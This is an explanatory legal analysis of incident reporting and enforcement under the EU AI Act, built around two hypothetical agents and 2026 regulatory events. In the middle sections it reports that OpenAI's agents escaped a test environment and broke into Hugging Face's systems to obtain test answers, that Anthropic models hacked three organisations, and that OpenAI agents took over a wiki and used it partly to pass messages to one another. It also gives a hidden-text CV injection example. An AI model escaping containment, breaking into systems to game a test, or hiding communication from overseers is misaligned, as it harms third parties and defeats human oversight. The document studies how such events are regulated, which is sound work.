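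| To whom | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for some agents |
| Within 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The same, or a "widespread infringement" across several countries |
| Within 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach | No such category |
| Within 10 days | A death | A death |
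| Within 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | The same |
| From when | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products |

For models, the Act only requires a report "without undue delay". The deadlines in days are commitments that signatories make under the Code of Practice. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories also send an update every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

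### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition mentions only systems, so the Code and the Commission's guidelines have to supply one for models.

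The most detailed explanation of Article 73 is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published on 26 September 2025. It does not appear to be final, since Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists it as a draft on a page that already gives the Omnibus dates, *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

Under the draft, a malfunction causes harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. The cause can be indirect. If Agent A discards well-qualified applicants because of their ethnicity and the recruiter considers only the rest, the agent's error has caused the harm, even though a person made the final choice.

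The European Commission interprets the part on fundamental rights as covering only infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. If Agent A failed to read one applicant's degree, that would therefore not be a serious incident. The Act's wording doesn't support this limit very well, because it requires "serious" harm to health and property but leaves the word out for fundamental rights. A court might expect a report even if the agent had discriminated against only one person.

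### A faulty update to Agent A

Suppose Agent A's firm installs a new version of its model in March 2028, and the agent starts excluding women with career breaks. An employer in Vienna notices on 6 March. It must inform the firm immediately and then inform the authority. The draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the firm doesn't answer within 24 hours, the employer must take over the firm's reporting duties.

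The firm has at most 15 days to report, but it is unclear when that period starts. The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) counts from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, while the draft guidance mentions only the provider. A cautious firm would count from the day the employer found out and report by 21 March.

A firm with customers in several countries may have only two days to report a serious incident, because that deadline applies to widespread infringements. An infringement can count as widespread if it harms people's collective interests in at least three member states at the same time and the same operator is responsible. An online update reaches every customer at once, so a fault that excludes women in Austria, Spain and Finland could easily qualify. The firm can send an incomplete report first and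 add the details later.

Article 73 forbids the firm from changing the agent, even to repair it, in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities about the changes. The draft guidance gives software updates, new configurations and modified log files as examples. The safest course is to stop the agent, save the faulty version with its prompt, memory and logs, and inform the authority before installing a corrected version. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

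If the firm relies on the exemption for older systems, it probably has no duty to report under Article 73 at all.

### Agents built on their provider's own model

Agent A's firm reports to national authorities because it bought its model from another company. If Agent B were high-risk, its company would report to the AI Office instead. The new Article 75(1a), in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires this for most high-risk systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the model. The main exceptions are AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, along with some systems from banks, police forces and border authorities. Reports to the AI Office have the same deadlines, and the Office passes the information to the authority in the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based.

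Agent B's company might have to send the AI Office two reports about one event, because its reporting duty as a model provider is separate. That duty applies whether or not the agent is high-risk.

### OpenAI's models in Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its agents left the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

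The incident fits the four results in Article 3(49) poorly. Nobody was hurt, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. KQED reported at the time that it was unclear whether the agents had taken data about Hugging Face's customers or partners. If they took personal data, there may have been a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, which has a 15-day reporting deadline. But the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which includes cyberattacks, clearly covers an intrusion into another company's systems. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it had five days to report the incident.

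Only OpenAI could have had a duty to report under the Act. Article 73 did not apply, because the high-risk rules had not yet taken effect and testing a model's hacking skills is not a listed high-risk use.

The five days start when the company learns that its model was involved. If OpenAI first learned this on 21 July, it had until 26 July. If it already knew on 16 July, it had to report by the day of its public statement. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Missed signs don't start the five days, so a company with poor monitoring can end up with more time to report than a careful one.

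### Whether the exemption for research applies

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI probably had no duty to report the event under the Act, for two reasons. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market, and the duties in Article 55 apply only to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

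This argument is weaker for the second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called only the research model a "pre-release model", which suggests that Sol was already on sale. If so, the exemption no longer covered tests of Sol, and OpenAI should have reported Sol's part in the attack. The argument would also fail if OpenAI had developed the research model from one already on sale, because the Commission would then treat the two as the same model.

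Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt, but the fact that Hugging Face's systems were real is a weak reason to reject the exemption. The Act uses the term for tests that a provider deliberately runs outside a laboratory to gather data, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents offline.

Küsters is probably right that the reporting rules don't cover a newly trained, unreleased model. This is a serious gap, because companies test dangerous abilities before release and often turn off safeguards to do so. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

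### Anthropic's incidents and milder cases

Anthropic announced on 31 July that its own models had hacked into three other organisations (Fortune, 2026). These incidents also happened during tests and fit the same five-day category. Anthropic's duty to report them depends on whether the models were already on the market.

Agents can also misbehave in less dramatic ways. Suppose Agent B's company lets it browse real websites during an internal test. The exemption for testing before release would not apply, because the agent's model is already on the market.

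If the agent sends a false tip about a crime to a police website and the police ignore it, the company probably has no duty to report this, because nobody was harmed and filling in a public form is unlikely to count as a cyberattack. If the police arrest somebody because of the tip, the harm to that person's rights could make it a serious incident, which the company would have to report within 15 days.

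Getting around a website's access restrictions could be a cybersecurity breach, but it is unlikely to be a "serious" one if it has little effect. If it isn't serious, no reporting deadline would apply.

### A report about a harmless incident

OpenAI did file a report about another event that had caused no measurable harm. Its agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to one another. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission confirmed the report in September but would not say when it had arrived.

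OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed the incident on 5 September, so if this was a serious cybersecurity breach, the five-day reporting deadline had probably passed by then. If it was only strange behaviour without serious consequences, OpenAI may have reported more than the law required. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which duty the report was meant to fulfil.

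Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the wiki. Even a strict reporting deadline is of little use if the company doesn't notice the incident.

### How the EU learned of the July incident

Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained publicly that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that he also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

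The complaint is a fair criticism of the system, because a regulator that relies on blog posts will miss whatever companies choose not to publish. It is less fair to the AI Office, which only gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, and OpenAI may have had no duty to tell the office sooner. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that both companies had informed EU officials about their incidents by August.

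The information they volunteered was not enough. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office judged the companies' documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November, Uuk summarised the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic:

- How many incidents had there been?
- Where was the EU affected?
- How had the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response?

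The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A good incident report would already have answered the first two questions, so the Commission apparently still lacked basic facts months after the breaches. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still examining the answers. People familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would be a separate violation from late reporting, and the research exemption could be an obstacle there too.

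### Near misses

Neither duty covers an incident that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Suppose hidden text in a CV leads Agent A to try to send 5,000 applications to a stranger, and the mail software blocks the message. Nobody is harmed, so the firm does not have to report the attempt under Article 73. But other providers may have the same weakness without the same block, and a warning could protect their applicants.

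This fits badly with the European Commission's aim of creating an early warning system. According to the Commission's draft guidance, the Act does not require reports of incidents that are not serious. The deployer's duty under Article 26 to report dangers helps a little, but the employer may never hear about a message that the firm's software blocked.

Arnold and Llerena find a similar problem in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which mostly require actual harm before a company must report. They would base the duty to report on whether governments could learn something new about the risks from an event, and would always require reports of model theft and loss of control.

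Reporting every near miss would be impractical, since permission software may block thousands of actions a week. For less urgent events, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports in which companies could combine and anonymise cases. A sensible rule for agents would require companies to report any escape from a test environment within days and summarise blocked actions a few times a year.

### Agents outside both duties

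The second gap concerns agents that are not high-risk and run on a model without systemic risk. Suppose a small firm sells an agent for maintaining servers, and it permanently deletes a client's order records. The agent's use is not on the Act's high-risk list and its model is not capable enough to fall under Article 55, so neither the firm nor the model's maker has to report the incident to an AI authority. If the firm sells the same agent to 300 other businesses, they may learn of the fault only when it affects them.

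If the agent ran on a more powerful model, the model's maker would have to report serious incidents, but it might never hear about the lost records, because the client would complain to the firm that sold the agent. It is also unclear whether deleting data counts as serious harm to property. In its draft guidance on high-risk systems, the Commission considers whether the damaged property can still serve its purpose and suggests that the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. That threshold works for a broken machine, but a database that the client built up itself has no purchase price.

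Other EU laws may require a report. If the records contained personal data, data protection law may require the client to notify its data protection authority. If the client provides an essential service such as electricity, the EU's cybersecurity rules require it to give a warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. But these reports come from the client and go to other authorities, which may not recognise that the same agent has caused similar losses elsewhere.

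## Who enforces the Act and what they have done so far

The Commission's AI Office and national market surveillance authorities share enforcement of the Act. The AI Office supervises the makers of all general-purpose models. Who supervises an agent depends mainly on whether the agent's provider also made its underlying model.

### Which authority supervises which agent

Under Article 75(1), as amended in the Official Journal of the European Union, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its general-purpose model. The Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, a legal category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. National authorities supervise most other systems.

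| Who or what | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| The model inside Agent A | AI Office |
| Agent A and the firm that sells it | National authority |
| An employer that uses Agent A | National authority |
| The model inside Agent B | AI Office |
| Agent B and the company that sells it | AI Office |
| A business that uses Agent B | National authority |
| An EU institution that uses either agent | European Data Protection Supervisor |

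The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the agent's provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. Suppose the property company that uses Agent B to run its social media account posts an unlabelled deepfake. The property company's national authority handles the missing label. If the picture also lacks a machine-readable mark, the AI Office handles that, because Agent B's provider is responsible for marking.

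An agent's supervisor can change even if its software doesn't. If Agent A's model supplier bought the 60-person firm, supervision of Agent A would move to the AI Office. If the haulage company set Agent B to screen job applicants, supervision of Agent B would move from the AI Office to a national authority, because the company would become the provider of a high-risk system that runs on another company's model.

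National authorities still supervise some systems whose provider also made the model. The exceptions are the same as for incident reports, and include AI in Annex I products and financial institutions' high-risk systems that are directly connected with financial services. A bank that trained its own model would therefore answer to its financial supervisor for an agent that assesses mortgage applicants, but probably to the AI Office for one that ranks its job applicants.

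A national authority that suspects Agent B's company of a breach must refer the case to the AI Office and give its reasons. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, and it must explain any refusal. Four months is a long wait for an authority whose citizens are complaining, but the company won't face 27 authorities with different views of the same product.

### From a first question to a ban on sales

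Suppose restaurant owners complain that Agent B phones them without saying that it is an AI. The AI Office could take the following steps, though it doesn't have to take all of them:

1. Simple request. The Office asks for recordings of calls. The company need not answer, but the Office can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer.
2. Binding decision. The company now has to answer, and the Office can also fine it for leaving things out. The company can challenge the decision in the Court of Justice.
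3. Investigation and access. If the Office has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can open a formal investigation. It can order the company to keep relevant data, explain how Agent B works and let officials test it.
4. Inspection. Officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Some countries require a judge's permission. The judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether it is necessary.
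5. Commitments. The company might promise that Agent B will identify itself in the first sentence of every call. The Office can make this promise binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks the promise or gave it incomplete information.
6. Corrective measures. Without an acceptable promise, the Office sends the company its preliminary findings. It can then formally find a breach, set a deadline for correcting it and impose a fine.
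7. Withdrawal. The Office can order Agent B off the market, after notifying the national authorities concerned.

The Commission's powers over the model come from other articles, which 高 lists as requests for information (Article 91), evaluations (Article 92), corrective measures (Article 93) and fines (Article 101). The Commission can evaluate a model if the provider's documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. These articles don't provide for inspections of the company's premises, so the Office would have to rely on documents and technical access to investigate a suspected loss-of-control risk in the model, even though it could search the premises of Agent B's company over a missing notice in phone calls.

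Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. A company could dispute this for a newly trained model by arguing that the company is not yet a provider.

The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model, which would affect every agent that runs on it. If the Commission withdrew Agent A's model, the 60-person firm would have to find another quickly, even though it had done nothing wrong. The Commission therefore has good reason to prefer narrower measures, such as blocking one dangerous capability, where they work.

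The national authority can demand Agent A's documentation and, under stricter conditions, its source code. If the authority finds that the agent presents a risk and breaks the rules, it can order the firm to correct or withdraw the agent within 15 working days at most. An equality body that suspects discrimination can also obtain the firm's test results, but since the Omnibus it has to request them through the market surveillance authority.

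The Commission is still working out the enforcement procedure. It adopted detailed rules for enforcement proceedings on 20 July 2026, according to Sorainen's *European legal update* (2026). The AI Office normally has five years to penalise a breach of the rules for AI systems. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a later draft under which any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years. Companies would see the evidence against them only through outside advisers. This would protect other firms' secrets but make it harder for a company's own engineers to spot a technical mistake in the case.

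### How high the fines can go

Article 99 sets maximum fines for AI systems, and Article 101 sets them for general-purpose models. For large companies, the maximum is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 99, small and medium-sized enterprises face the lower of the two.

| Breach | Maximum in the Act | Agent A's firm (€12 million turnover) | Agent B's company (€20 billion turnover) |
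|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €840,000 | €1.4 billion |
| Most other duties for AI systems | €15 million or 3% | €360,000 | €600 million |
| Incorrect information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €120,000 | €200 million |
| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | None, because it buys its model in | €600 million |

Without the lower limit, a missing notice in an email could in theory cost Agent A's firm €15 million, more than it earns in a year.

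The Omnibus gave small mid-caps the lower limit for most breaches but not for banned practices. One with a turnover of €100 million could pay at most €3 million for failing to label a deepfake but up to €35 million for harmful manipulation.

Article 101 sets no lower maximum fine for small firms. A start-up with a turnover of €12 million that trained its own general-purpose model could face a fine of up to €15 million. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to fine the start-up that much, but a small model maker, unlike Agent A's firm, can't rely on a fixed limit.

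The AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for any breach, even of duties that Article 99 doesn't list, such as AI literacy. If Agent B's company ignored that duty, it would risk a fine of up to 3%. The penalty for Agent A's firm would depend on national law and might only be a warning.

The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses an inspection, ignores a binding request or fails to correct a breach. The limit is 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. Read literally, the second half would allow €1 billion a day for Agent B's company. Lawmakers almost certainly meant 5% of average daily turnover:

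€20 billion ÷ 365 × 5% ≈ €2.7 million a day

At that rate, the penalties would exceed the €600 million maximum fine after 219 days. Article 101 has no daily penalties for model providers, so a company risks less by delaying answers about its model than by delaying answers about its agent.

### Three ways to report a breach

The AI Office's enforcement powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists three channels through which people can report breaches to it.

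Any person or organisation with grounds to believe that a provider has broken the Act can use the complaint tool. Latvijas Banka notes that complaints may be in any official EU language but must concern a system that the AI Office supervises directly. A restaurant owner can therefore use the tool to complain about Agent B, but a rejected applicant who wants to complain about Agent A has to find the right national authority.

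Companies that build on someone else's model can use a second channel. Agent A's firm could use it to report a supplier that withholds documentation it must provide.

The whistleblower tool is for people who work with a provider, for example an engineer at Agent B's company who knows the company hid a bad test result. The Office has to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Since 2 August, EU law has protected these whistleblowers against retaliation.

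PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that only whistleblowers can remain anonymous. The AI Office treats all reports as confidential, but a supplier may easily guess which customer complained about an unusual problem. A small firm that depends on one model may therefore decide not to complain.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients and dates the requests to 1 September. That was probably the day the Commission confirmed them at a press briefing, which is described in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

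According to TIC's en la Web, the requests covered the safety and security of the most advanced models, as well as copyright and transparency. On copyright and transparency, they focused on companies that had stayed away from voluntary talks with the Office or had not published a summary of their training content.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, found the Office "very cooperative" before August. He infers from the requests that the Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose or pose systemic risk, written the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

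Each document was titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, answering such a request is voluntary. A model provider has more reason to be careful, because Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with an Article 91 request or for answering it incorrectly.

### No fines so far

In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about their agents' break-ins at other organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as the first real test of the Act.

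Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations in December 2026, although the decision could be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. By early December the Commission had not publicly announced a formal investigation or a fine under the Act.

Some well-known EU cases about AI or large technology companies fall under laws other than the AI Act. The investigation into X over sexualised images from its Grok tool began in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. In July, the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google for breaching the Digital Markets Act.

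### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in late July, according to a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100.

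If the 38 people in the safety team concentrated on the ten most advanced providers, each provider would have fewer than four people overseeing it. They would have to read the company's reports, test its models and follow up its incidents, while the company might have hundreds of people working on the same models. The Office can get help with testing from the 60 members of the scientific panel and from outside evaluators it hires, but officials still have to make the decisions and defend them in court.

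The Commission has asked for 38 more posts but will get them only if the EU's 2027 budget includes them. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission expects about 40 new positions in the two enforcement units during 2027. Lawmakers added a promise of "adequate resources" to the Act through the Omnibus, but made it subject to the same budget procedure.

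### National authorities are further behind

Each member state had to name its authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. More may have done so since. When enforcement began in August, the Commission was still calling on member states to designate their authorities properly and give them enough resources.

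The delay in the high-risk rules makes the lack of a working national authority less urgent for some of Agent A's duties, but national authorities must also enforce the bans and the transparency duties, which already apply to the agent. In a country without a working authority, an applicant who receives an unmarked email from the agent has nobody to complain to under the Act. The firm's competitors that comply also lose out, because they pay for notices and marks that others can omit without consequences.

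A national authority has to send its suspicions about Agent B through its country's single point of contact, so a country without one also has no proper way to ask the AI Office to act.

The digital rights group epicenter.works shares a civil-society statement warning that authorities can't prevent harm if governments don't give them powers and money. It also criticises member states that have not passed the national laws needed for enforcement. In a small sign of progress, member states exchanged experiences of market surveillance and the bans at a meeting of the AI Board on 18 November, Uuk reports.

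### Whether enforcement is too slow

Before the AI Office gained its powers, researchers and civil-society groups wrote a letter urging the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, criticised Europe's "silence" after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

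In a November open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other non-profits called for full enforcement of the rules on advanced models. Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined them. They want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fine companies and remove models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies declare about things like their computing power and test results.

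The Commission describes its approach as a "constructive dialogue" with providers, while it monitors the market and concerns from citizens and national regulators. It has good reasons not to rush, since it gained its powers only in August and companies can challenge its decisions in court. If it lost its first major case, perhaps because the research exemption turned out to cover OpenAI's tests, its later cases would be weaker.

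Other critics fear that Europe regulates too much. In July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, including the rules for general-purpose models. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that the Commission refused a general pause at that stage. The Commission later proposed the delay for high-risk systems but left the model rules on schedule. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), by 27 entrepreneurs and 27 scientists, lists "Simplification over Suffocation" first among five priorities for EU leaders.

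The Commission also faces pressure from abroad. After the Google fine, US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most companies with the most advanced models are American, and the Commission that would fine them also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. An independent regulator could more easily ignore such threats.

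The Commission sent its first requests to more than 30 companies within three weeks, so the criticism that it was slow is not very convincing for that stage. The criticism is more convincing for what followed, because by December the Commission had collected many of the companies' own statements but had not announced any evaluations of models. The letter's most useful proposal is therefore to check those statements. The Commission can evaluate a model without first proving a breach, and an evaluation poses little risk to a company whose test results are accurate.

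Checking the largest model makers also needn't conflict with simplifying the rules. It would add no paperwork for Agent A's firm, which relies on its supplier's documentation and can't verify it. The complaint about over-regulation is stronger for the high-risk duties, where a firm of 60 people has to do much of the work itself.
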